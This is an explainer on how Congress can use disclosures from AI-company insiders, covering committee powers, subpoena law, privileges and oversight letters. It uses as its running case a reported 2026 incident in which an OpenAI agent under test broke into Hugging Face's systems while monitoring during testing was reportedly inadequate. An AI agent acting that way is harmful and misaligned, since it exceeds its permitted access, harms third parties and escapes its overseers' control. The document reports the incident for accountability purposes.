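# What Congress can do with a disclosure from an AI company insider

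## Who in Congress can act on a disclosure

Congress, the US federal legislature, has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, who face election every two years, and the Senate has 100 members, who serve six-year terms. Congress writes federal law, decides what the government may spend, and investigates problems that may call for new law. Some of what its members learn comes from insiders at AI developers, who are current or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of a company's work. A disclosure is information or documents that an insider gives to a member, a committee or congressional staff.

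A disclosure may show that an AI company has broken the law or is creating a danger that no law covers. In either case, members of Congress cannot fine the company, order it to switch off a model or charge its executives. Those powers belong to the executive branch. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, bring their own cases. Judges and juries then decide whether a defendant broke the law. Congress can write rules for all AI developers, but Article I of the Constitution bars it from passing a bill of attainder, a statute that declares someone guilty and punishes them without a trial.

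Congress has broad power to investigate private individuals and corporations as well as government agencies. The Constitution doesn't mention investigations, but the Supreme Court treats the power as an essential part of lawmaking, according to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a primer by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Service's longer *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) is mainly about supervising agencies, but notes that its lessons generally apply to private companies too.

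### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. During the test, the agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

The break-in soon became public, but it is harder for an outsider to establish what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A group of House Democrats repeated this account in an October 29 letter to OpenAI, which *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) summarized. The lawmakers added that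 OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August 31 answers to Congress.

For now, the warnings rest on a press report that lawmakers have taken up. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests closer monitoring could have caught the agent in time, which was the employees' general point. It is weaker evidence that the tools available at the time could have done so, because OpenAI used newer ones and already knew what had happened.

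An insider could settle much of this with a few documents showing the warnings, their dates, their recipients, and the replies. What happened next would depend a good deal on who in Congress received those documents.

### What each actor can do alone

Staff usually see a disclosure first. They talk to the insider, often with the insider's lawyer present, compare the documents with what is already public, and look for someone who can confirm the account. Then they have to work out what their boss has the power to do.

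An individual member can do a good deal with a disclosure but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Any member may send the company an oversight letter, which requests answers or documents but which the company has no legal duty to answer. Any member may also draft a bill, pass the evidence to a prosecutor or agency, or talk to reporters. The Congressional Research Service notes that members may seek voluntary cooperation from private persons and conduct their own oversight, though this is harder without a committee's power to compel cooperation. A member of the House committee holding a hearing also gets up to five minutes to question each witness.

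The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress, but not insiders, from being sued or prosecuted over legislative acts such as floor speeches. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on it to publicize the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. When Gravel could not get the floor of the Senate, he called a night session of the minor subcommittee on public buildings and read from the papers there. A year later the Supreme Court agreed that the clause covered what he and his aide had done at that session. Every member has this immunity, but Gravel could hold a hearing because he chaired a subcommittee.

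The ranking member is the senior minority-party member of a committee. Ranking members have committee staff, who can interview an insider at length and publish their own report, and the press takes ranking members seriously. However, they do not control the committee's agenda, and neither they nor ordinary members can start an official hearing or investigation or issue a congressional subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for testimony or documents. The minority has a limited right to call its own witnesses, but only at a hearing that someone else has called. Ranking members are somewhat more powerful in the Senate than in the House, because most Senate committees require the chair to get the ranking member's consent or win a vote before issuing a subpoena.

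The chair leads the committee, belongs to the majority party, and decides what the committee works on. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, lists the chair's powers as subpoena power, the hearing agenda, control of oversight, and authority over markups, the sessions at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. For a technical disclosure, the staff may matter as much as any of these powers, because somebody has to read the test logs and interview the engineers, and keep at it for months. The Congressional Research Service includes experienced investigative staff and a chair committed to sustained oversight among the things that make oversight effective.

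Some steps require a vote. A full committee votes to send a bill to its chamber. The chamber votes to pass the bill, to hold someone in contempt of Congress for defying a subpoena, or to set up a new committee. For a bill to become law, both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

### Which committee can claim an AI company

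A committee has only the powers its chamber has given it, and it may investigate only the subjects that the chamber's rules assign to it (its jurisdiction). Neither chamber has a standing committee on AI, so several committees have jurisdiction over different parts of an AI company's conduct.

| Committee | Subjects relevant to an AI company | What it could take up in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
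| Senate Judiciary | Criminal law, antitrust, civil liberties, the Justice Department | Whether computer-crime law fits a break-in by an AI agent |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, technology, the FTC | What testing and monitoring the law should require of developers |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Domestic security, the workings of government | The threat that escaped or misused agents pose to other networks |
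| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | Employment and working conditions | How a company treats staff who raise safety concerns |
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, communications | Duties of developers, as in Senate Commerce |
| House Homeland Security | Domestic security, federal cybersecurity agencies | Whether and when the company must report a breach to the government |
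| House Oversight and Government Reform | Federal operations and purchasing | What agencies that buy or test the company's models knew |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Federal research, technical standards | Methods for testing agents safely |

The House Oversight Committee may investigate almost any matter under House rules, even one that belongs to another committee. Its nearest Senate equivalent is the Homeland Security Committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), which has broad jurisdiction and its own investigative staff.

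The overlap lets an insider choose a committee, and that choice affects how the evidence is used. The two employees' reported warnings could lead to an inquiry into workplace retaliation at HELP, while at Commerce the same emails would more likely lead to a bill on testing standards. Overlap also makes it easy for each committee to leave a hard technical subject to the others. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has suggested that the Senate create a select committee, a special panel devoted to AI. In a letter published on November 19 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he argued that it could complement the existing committees and help the Senate keep pace with the technology. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly on AI. Until the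 Senate creates such a panel, a disclosure has to go to an existing committee.

### Why the majority matters most

The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident was an early test of what interested members of Congress can achieve without a majority. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to ask for public hearings on the previous month's AI security incidents. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about the causes, any negligence by the companies, and the regulation that would prevent a repeat.

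Casar chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus at the time, but a caucus is a voluntary association of like-minded members and has no investigative powers. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that the minority could neither convene a hearing nor compel a witness, and that Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled the schedule. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and afterwards spoke of a light-touch framework for AI. Casar's side could keep collecting signatures, but signatures from less than a majority of the whole House would not have produced a hearing.

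A dispute over the chip designer Nvidia showed the same thing in November, after the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected both parties' reactions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said Huang and the board still owed Congress answers about export controls. Senator Andy Kim, another Democrat, wanted Huang, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify to that committee under oath, but Lutnick was no longer on the witness list for its December 3 hearing. In the House, where several Republicans were also angry about the reinstatement, three committees with Republican chairs had already scheduled a transcribed interview with Huang for December 1.

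Seniority matters mostly within a party. Seniority, party rules and internal votes determine who chairs Senate committees, and seniority has traditionally counted most, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. A long-serving senator in the minority party cannot call a hearing, even though a newer senator in the majority who chairs a subcommittee can.

### Who takes the gavels in January 2027

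Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, 2026. Early the next morning, ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026) projected a Senate majority of 53 seats to 43, with four races still to call. Two weeks later, Hickenlooper wrote that his party could end up with as many as 56. The 120th Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Republicans chair the committees until then, so a disclosure made in December would go to committees whose leaders are about to be replaced.

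Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is due to become Speaker. Chuck Schumer will lead the new Senate majority after defeating a challenge from Chris Van Hollen (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*).

Some of the committee posts are more settled than others. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire will chair Senate Homeland Security, and one of her first hearings will deal with AI risks (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026), so her committee is an obvious place for an insider to go first. Sheldon Whitehouse plans to succeed Dick Durbin, who is retiring, as the top Democrat on Senate Judiciary. Frank Pallone is in line to lead House Energy and Commerce. Robert Garcia already calls himself the incoming chairman of House Oversight (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Incoming Oversight Chairman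 Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority*, 2026). Zoe Lofgren has said only that she will seek the chair of House Science (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Garcia's and Lofgren's staffs both take tips from whistleblowers through their websites.

By custom, the ranking member usually becomes chair when their party wins the majority, and that is the best guide for the other three committees. When the outgoing Congress opened in January 2025, the ranking members were Maria Cantwell at Senate Commerce, Bernie Sanders (an independent who caucuses with the Democrats) at HELP and Bennie Thompson at House Homeland Security.

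A Democratic chair may not want to pursue an AI company. Democrats do not fully agree on AI, according to Bracy. Casar and Sanders want to curb the development of superintelligence, while Representative Scott Peters of California has called the AI debate so far populist and short on facts. The election changed who can demand evidence from an AI company, but Donald Trump remains president and his appointees still run the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute one.

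### What lapses when a Congress ends

Each Congress lasts two years. A bill that has not become law by the end of it dies, and its sponsors must start over by reintroducing it in the next Congress. A bill prompted by a disclosure in the summer of 2026 has until January 3, 2027, to become law.

Investigations end differently in the two chambers. The House elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027, and the new House then elects a Speaker, adopts rules and sets up its committees. Unfinished House inquiries stop unless the new committees take them up. House subpoenas also expire, as the federal appeals court in Washington noted in 2008 in a dispute over testimony from former White House counsel Harriet Miers.

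The Senate is a continuing body. Only about a third of its seats are up at each election, so most senators carry over and the chamber's rules stay in force without a new vote. The Supreme Court relied on that continuity in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), when it held that a dispute over testimony to a Senate committee was not moot just because the Congress in which it began had ended. A Senate committee's inquiry can therefore continue when a new Congress begins in January, although a new chair can drop it.

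Even in the Senate, the handover may take a while. Committee memberships carry over until the Senate adopts a resolution reorganizing them. Democrats gained the majority on January 20, 2021, but the Senate did not adopt that resolution until February 3. In the meantime, Republican Lindsey Graham still chaired the Judiciary Committee and turned down a Democratic request for an early hearing on Merrick Garland's nomination as attorney general.

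Papers that an insider gives to a committee are official records and stay with the chamber, but those in a member's personal office belong by long custom to the member, who may take them when leaving Congress.

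## Legislative purpose and the limits on investigating a private company

An insider's documents rarely answer every question, so a committee that takes a disclosure seriously will soon want more information from the company. The company's lawyers will then ask whether Congress may investigate the subject, and whether some right or privilege lets the company withhold the material. Courts have given Congress wide latitude to choose what it investigates. Rights and privileges protect a company somewhat better than a challenge to the subject does, although some of the objections companies raise most often have no legal force against Congress.

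### The argument for a power to compel

The Supreme Court derives Congress's power to compel evidence from its power to make law, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress may legislate on a subject. For AI companies the usual basis is its power to regulate interstate commerce.
2. It cannot legislate well on that subject without facts, and it often has to get them from others.
3. The people who have the facts do not always hand them over when asked, and what they volunteer may be incomplete.
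4. The power to legislate on a subject therefore includes a power to compel facts about it.

If lawmaking is the only reason Congress may compel anyone to testify, it may not compel testimony where no law could result, or in order to put someone on trial and punish them. Lawyers call this limit the requirement of a legislative purpose.

The legislative purpose requirement is easy to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee does not have to announce its goal in advance, and an inquiry can be valid even if it produces no result. Checking how an existing law works and finding out whether the country needs a new one both count as legislative purposes.

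### How the Supreme Court set the limits

Companies would most like courts to follow *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880). The House was investigating a failed real estate pool in Washington whose investors included Jay Cooke & Company, a bankrupt bank that owed the government money. Hallet Kilbourn, who managed the pool, refused to name its members or produce its records, and the House jailed him for 45 days. He sued, and the Supreme Court sided with him. The justices reasoned that a bankruptcy court was already dealing with the bank's debts and that the House inquiry could not have led to any valid law. The Court has since called the opinion's language loose and its narrow view of Congress's power to investigate severely discredited. In *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies in these inquiries, said it had found no later case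 in which this defense succeeded.

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee wanted to know why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, in which oil companies had bribed their way to leases of government oil fields. The committee subpoenaed Daugherty's brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. The opinion records that it demanded the bank's deposit ledgers and details of accounts with withdrawals of $25,000 or more. Mally Daugherty refused, and the Senate had him arrested. A lower court freed him, reasoning that the Senate was really putting his brother on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department does its work, so the Court presumed that the Senate was seeking facts for that purpose.

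In the 1950s the House Un-American Activities Committee used this power broadly to hunt for Communists. John Watkins, a union organizer, told the committee about his own past but refused to name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating or why its questions were relevant. The justices added that Congress is not a law enforcement agency and has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure.

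Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court retreated. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former psychology instructor, had cited the First Amendment in refusing to tell the same committee whether he was a Communist. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority found that the government's interest in the answers outweighed his interest in silence, and it declined to examine the committee's motives.

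*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) is the case closest to a demand for corporate records. The Fund ran coffeehouses near military bases and helped publish underground newspapers, and both became outlets for soldiers who opposed the Vietnam War. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the Fund's bank for every record of the Fund's account. The Fund sued, saying that the senators meant to harass it and scare off its donors. The Supreme Court held that Congress could investigate the source of money for activities that might damage military morale, and that an allegation of bad motives did not change this.

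In April 2019 three House committees issued four subpoenas for information about the finances of President Donald Trump, his family and his businesses to his accountants, Mazars, and two banks, Deutsche Bank and Capital One. Lower courts upheld the subpoenas under the usual rule. In *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) the Supreme Court held 7–2 that those courts had taken too little account of the president's position, and sent the cases back. It told the lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether each subpoena was broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much each subpoena burdened the president.

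### Why a company does not get the president's test

AI companies would benefit from the *Mazars* test. A lab could argue that Congress might learn about safety testing from competitors or academics, or that a request for two years of email was broader than any bill required.

The U.S. Supreme Court's reasons do not extend to companies, however. Congress and the president are rivals who must keep dealing with each other, and for two centuries they had settled their disputes over papers by bargaining. An unlimited subpoena power would let Congress stop bargaining and gain power at the president's expense. The president is also the only person who alone makes up a branch of government, so a demand for the president's personal papers can become a way to control the office. A subpoena for OpenAI's test logs does not upset the separation of powers, because OpenAI is not a branch of government.

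Gibson Dunn reads *Mazars* more broadly, as in effect requiring Congress to explain how the records relate to the legislation under consideration. The Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the opinion to suggest that the justices meant to change the rules for inquiries that do not involve the president. Its reading is better supported, because the Court distinguished *Barenblatt* and *Eastland* without overruling them. Even so, a committee that gives this explanation will be harder to resist. The stricter test could also apply to a subpoena that asks a company for the president's own information, since the *Mazars* subpoenas went to private firms.

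Information that Congress demands from an AI company only has to relate to a subject on which Congress could legislate. A company might also argue that lawmakers don't need its internal email, citing a 1974 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a Senate subpoena for President Nixon's Watergate tapes. The court reasoned partly that lawmakers seldom need a precise reconstruction of past events to write a law. But in that case the Senate had to show that the tapes were critical to its work, because Nixon had claimed executive privilege.

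### Three inquiries tested against the rule

A committee investigating whether AI labs in general skip safety tests to meet release dates would have about as clear a legislative purpose as a committee could have, because Congress can regulate products sold across state lines and could require tests or set penalties for skipping them. The reported warnings by two OpenAI employees before the Hugging Face break-in would be relevant evidence, and so would the equivalent emails at OpenAI's competitors. The committee could investigate before anyone had drafted a bill.

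An inquiry into whether one named lab broke a contract is harder to justify. If the lab had promised a business customer to run certain tests and had not run them, a committee that tried to decide whether the lab was in breach and what it owed would be doing a court's job, which was the House's mistake in *Kilbourn*. The committee could still demand the same contract to learn whether private promises about testing work or whether a statute should replace them. In the Deutsche Bank half of the *Mazars* litigation, the appeals court in New York accepted that one customer's dealings could serve as a case study for banking law. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside because of the president's position, not because of any general objection to case studies.

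If the contract was with a federal agency, the committee's position would be much stronger, because Congress oversees how agencies spend public money. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the Supreme Court held in *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), another Teapot Dome case, that Congress could investigate the oilman Harry Sinclair's personal dealings with the Secretary of the Interior. Sinclair objected that the government was already suing over the leases. The Court answered that a committee may seek facts for its own work even if they would also be useful in a lawsuit.

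An inquiry meant only to shame an executive is invalid in principle, but a court would rarely find that a committee had conducted one, because judges look at the subject of the inquiry and not at what its chair hopes to gain. In 2016, when the classified-advertising site Backpage and its chief executive resisted a subpoena about sex trafficking from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), a federal judge declined to use the senators' public statements to judge their motives. An executive could reasonably refuse to discuss a divorce that had nothing to do with the company, but would have to explain why he overruled the safety staff, even under hostile questioning on camera.

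The legislative-purpose test excludes very little when Congress investigates an AI company. At oral argument in *Mazars*, the House's lawyer could not identify any type of information unrelated to possible legislation. The justices saw that as a reason to protect the president's papers, but they have not used it to narrow inquiries into businesses. A company that wants to withhold information usually needs a more specific defense.

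### First Amendment

The First Amendment limits congressional investigations as well as legislation. Under *Barenblatt*, though, a witness who invokes it has no automatic right to refuse, because courts balance the competing interests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never relied on the amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena or reverse a contempt conviction. The Court came closest in *United States v. Rumely* (1953), which concerned a publisher of political books, but it avoided the constitutional question by reading a committee's authority over "lobbying activities" to cover only direct approaches to Congress.

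Congress has sometimes yielded to First Amendment objections that might not have won in court. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the unused footage from *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a CBS documentary, to see whether the editing had been deceptive. Frank Stanton, the network's president, refused to supply it. The full committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend holding him in contempt, but the House sent the matter back to the committee after several members warned of a chilling effect on the press.

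The argument would be strongest for an AI company if a committee sought the company's private discussions of political advocacy, or the names of people who had joined it in a campaign against regulation. The argument would do little to protect a record showing that an AI agent had failed a security test.

### Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches also applies to Congress. A company can therefore argue that a subpoena is too broad or burdensome, but the argument is weak. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a congressional demand for all of an organization's records, correspondence and memoranda on specified subjects. The Court reasoned that the breadth of the inquiry justified a broad subpoena, and that the committee could not have been expected to know exactly which files the organization kept.

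An insider who knows the name of the testing team and the dates of its meetings can help the committee request fewer documents. A narrow request is harder to call unreasonable, and it makes it harder for the company to hide the important documents among thousands of others.

### Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, which a committee must respect, is the strongest protection an individual witness has. A witness, such as an executive, may refuse to answer if the answer could reasonably help a prosecutor, even while denying any crime.

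A corporation cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the privilege is personal and that, because a state charters a corporation, the government may examine whether it has abused its powers. Later cases applied the rule to unions and small partnerships. Executives also cannot use their own privilege to withhold company records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court reasoned that a person who hands over corporate documents acts as the corporation's agent, even if the documents incriminate that person. An AI company's chief executive could therefore decline to testify about a concealed test failure, but the company would still have to produce the test report.

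The privilege against self-incrimination does not cover the contents of personal papers that a witness wrote voluntarily, but handing them over may amount to admitting that they exist, that the witness has them and that they are genuine. If a committee already knows these things, the witness adds almost nothing by complying, and the privilege no longer applies. Once an insider has told a committee about an executive's private notebook and where it is, the executive will find it harder to claim that producing it would be self-incriminating.

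Congress can also override the privilege by obtaining immunity for the witness. A chamber by majority vote, or a full committee by a two-thirds vote, may apply for a court order requiring the witness to testify. It must give at least ten days' notice to the attorney general, who can ask for up to 20 more days of delay. Prosecutors may not then use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness, except in a case of perjury or contempt. They may still bring charges based on independent evidence, but proving that it is independent can be difficult. Because of that difficulty, Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions did not survive appeal, so a committee that wants an executive prosecuted has reason to hesitate before seeking immunity for that executive.

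### Attorney-client privilege

It is unsettled whether attorney-client privilege binds Congress, but Congress often accepts claims of it. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Judges developed it as part of the common law, and both chambers have long maintained that rules made for courts cannot limit their constitutional power to investigate. Under the House Science Committee's rules, for example, the chair decides whether to accept a privilege claim, and the committee may overrule the chair.

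In *Mazars* the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep attorney-client privilege. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it may only describe the committees' habit of accepting such claims. Two defense lawyers, Kelner and Smith, nevertheless think it has strengthened companies' position in negotiations (*Congress's Sweeping Power to Conduct Investigations*, 2023). They point out that when the law professor John Eastman claimed privilege against the House's January 6 committee, the House disputed whether his documents were privileged but did not argue that it could take them even if they were.

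A committee is likely to consider how much it needs the material, whether it can get it elsewhere, and whether a court would accept the privilege claim. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a lab might hire outside lawyers to investigate. Their advice would have a good claim to protection, but the agent's logs would not, because sending an ordinary business record to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

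### Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

Companies often object that documents contain trade secrets, such as training methods or the details of an unreleased model. A committee may accept this objection but does not have to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to reveal such information without authorization, but nothing in its history suggests that Congress meant to cover itself or its staff. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee is not public disclosure.

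The company's main worry is what happens to its information after the committee receives it. Kelner and Smith warn that a committee gives no binding guarantee of confidentiality and may release anything it receives, in a report, at a hearing or through a leak. A company can try to negotiate redactions or a supervised reading session. A committee will often have good reason to agree, because it needs to know whether the lab ran a test and what the result was, and it can usually learn that without a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Holding the weights would also make the committee a target for thieves.

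A nondisclosure agreement is weaker still as a defense to a subpoena, because private parties cannot contract away the power of Congress to hear a witness. Whether a company could enforce the agreement against an insider who *volunteers* information is less certain, and may depend on the wording, the state's contract law, any whistleblower statute that applies, and whether the information reveals a crime or a public danger. This uncertainty can frighten an insider even if the company would lose. A committee can issue a "friendly subpoena" to give a willing witness legal cover. The insider's lawyer should raise this option before the insider hands over any documents, since a later subpoena may not excuse an earlier breach.

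### Users' chat logs

A committee investigating whether a chatbot had encouraged violence might want to read users' conversations with it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public may disclose the contents of those communications. It has exceptions for a user's consent and for law enforcement officers with the right legal process, but none for a congressional subpoena.

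The effect on Congress is unsettled. A committee could argue that when Congress limits its own access, it does so expressly, as in the law that specifies which committees may see tax returns. The company could reply that the Act bars disclosure to any person or entity, not just the public, so the court rulings on public disclosure do not help the committee. How the Act applies to a conversation with an AI model is also uncertain, because it was written with email and remote data storage in mind. The company is arguably the recipient of a user's messages, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.

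Much of what a committee needs lies outside this dispute. The logs of an agent that OpenAI was testing internally are OpenAI's own records. For a consumer product, the committee could ask users for consent or request statistics and conversations with identities removed. The Act also gives less protection to account details, such as login times, than to the text of messages.

### Why companies can rarely sue to stop a subpoena

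A company that receives an ordinary subpoena in a lawsuit can ask the judge to cancel or narrow it. It generally cannot do this with a congressional subpoena because of the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members may not be "questioned in any other Place" about their legislative speech.

*Eastland* extended this protection to subpoenas. The U.S. Supreme Court first held that investigating is part of legislating and that issuing a subpoena is a legitimate way to investigate. It then found that this subpoena concerned a subject on which Congress could legislate. Because the clause's protection is absolute within the legislative sphere, the courts could not interfere, regardless of the Fund's claims about the senators' motives or its own First Amendment rights. The subcommittee's chief counsel had the same immunity as the senators.

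A company that wants to challenge a subpoena must therefore refuse to comply and raise its defenses later, if Congress seeks to punish it for contempt or asks a court to enforce the subpoena. This is risky because the company must refuse before it knows whether its defenses are valid. Nagy (2015), in *A New Rule on Obtaining Membership Information*, criticized *Eastland* for possibly leaving First Amendment rights better protected against state legislators than against Congress, even though the amendment names Congress.

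There is an exception when someone else holds the records. A bank or cloud provider may have no reason to risk contempt for a customer, so the customer could lose its rights before a judge had considered them. Courts have therefore let customers sue the custodian, as Trump did to challenge the Mazars subpoena. An AI company whose files are on another company's servers might do the same. A court would hear its case but would probably rule against it. In 2018 a federal judge heard such a challenge from Fusion GPS, the research firm behind a dossier on Trump, and refused to stop its bank from giving records to a House committee.

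A lawsuit can delay an inquiry for years even if it fails. Senator James Eastland signed the subpoena for the Fund's bank records on May 28, 1970, and an appeals court soon put it on hold. The Supreme Court ruled for him on May 27, 1975. A House committee's subpoena would expire at least twice during a delay that long.

### What a member may reveal

The same clause lets a member put a company's secrets on the record, just as Senator Gravel put all 47 volumes of the Pentagon Papers on the record. In the litigation that led to *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the government objected that a history of the Vietnam War was outside the jurisdiction of a subcommittee on public buildings. Gravel replied that the cost of the war affected the money available for buildings. The trial judge rejected the government's objection without assessing the strength of Gravel's explanation.

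A member could read an AI company's internal safety report aloud at a hearing or on the floor, and the company could not sue the member for it. The chamber could still discipline a member who broke its rules on confidential material.

The Speech or Debate Clause gives members less protection outside the chamber. Gravel reportedly also arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print the papers. The Supreme Court held that this was not a legislative act, so a grand jury could question his aide, Leonard Rodberg, about it. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), it held that the clause did not protect a senator's newsletters and press releases either. A member who wants to publicize an insider's documents is therefore safer putting them into the hearing record than posting them online.

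This immunity does not extend to the insider. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled that the grand jury could ask Rodberg where the senator's classified documents had come from, as long as the questions did not touch on a legislative act. A senator may be immune for reading a document aloud while prosecutors, or a company's lawyers, look for the person who supplied it.

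## Oversight letters and why companies answer them

Most congressional inquiries into a company begin with an oversight letter. Lawmakers usually use it to explain their concerns, ask numbered questions and set a deadline about two weeks away. A company can ignore the letter without breaking the law.

Letters are easy to mistake for subpoenas because members like to call them demands, but only refusing a subpoena can lead to contempt proceedings.

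A preservation request asks the recipient to keep records, not to hand them over. Staff send one when they fear a company will delete messages or logs, perhaps under a routine schedule. The request creates no general duty to keep everything, but it makes a later deletion much harder to explain as routine. Federal law makes it a crime to corruptly destroy records to keep them out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress that has not started yet. On October 28, 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) told President Trump that he must preserve any prompts he or his staff had typed into AI chatbots for official work. That duty came from the law on presidential records, which has no equivalent for an AI company's test logs. An insider who knows where the logs are and when the system erases them can tell staff what to ask the company to keep.

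Some letters are public statements, written more for reporters and voters than for the addressee. Many letters both seek information and make a public statement. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and his office publicized the letter the same day in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). They asked for some facts, such as when the agent first reached the internet. They also asked whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no repeat, which no company could honestly promise.

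### Why a company answers

A company answers partly because of what could happen if it doesn't. A committee chair who gets no reply can seek a subpoena. Members of the minority cannot, but they may be in the majority later. OpenAI answered Casar nine weeks before the election that gave his party control of the House.

Companies also answer oversight letters to avoid bad publicity. If a company ignores a published letter, the member who wrote it can publicize the silence, and customers, investors and employees may wonder what the company is hiding. A reply lets the company give its own account and choose the supporting documents. AI developers want favorable rules and government contracts from Congress, so they gain little by offending the members who vote on these matters.

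These are reasons for a company to reply, but much weaker reasons to send everything the letter requests, since a partial reply avoids most of the embarrassment of silence. A full reply could help competitors or people suing the company. Courts are also more likely to find that a company has given up attorney-client privilege if it volunteered the documents than if Congress compelled it to produce them. Lawyers may therefore advise a client to hold its most sensitive files until a subpoena arrives.

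Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An oversight letter can make withholding information riskier, but the company still decides what to release.

### What an insider adds

Staff who know only what a company has published tend to ask general questions, which the company can answer truthfully without revealing much. If they ask how OpenAI monitors its models during testing, they will probably get a description of the policy. An insider can tell them which tests did not follow the policy, who approved the exception and what the relevant document is called.

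Casar's letter included a more precise question. The lawmakers had read in press reports that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. They asked whether this was accurate, why OpenAI did this and whether it had changed. OpenAI could confirm the report, deny it or leave the question conspicuously unanswered.

An insider can also check a company's reply. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both of Massachusetts, cited an example in an August 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up. Few people outside the two companies could have known that the denial was wrong.

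Precise questions can expose the insider, however. If four people attended a meeting, a letter that mentions it narrows the company's suspects to those four. Staff can reduce the risk by asking about all meetings on a subject over several months, but this gives the company more room to be vague.

### When a misleading reply is a crime

A company may refuse to answer a letter, but lying in the answer can be a crime. The federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. It also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device." A statement is material if it could influence the official decision at issue. The speaker does not have to be under oath, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

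The statute applies more narrowly in matters before Congress. It covers administrative business, such as claims for payment and documents required by law, but subsection (c)(2) otherwise limits it to "any investigation or review, conducted pursuant to the authority of any committee" or of a subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. The investigation or review must also follow the chamber's rules. The statute therefore doesn't cover ordinary mail to members, in which constituents often exaggerate.

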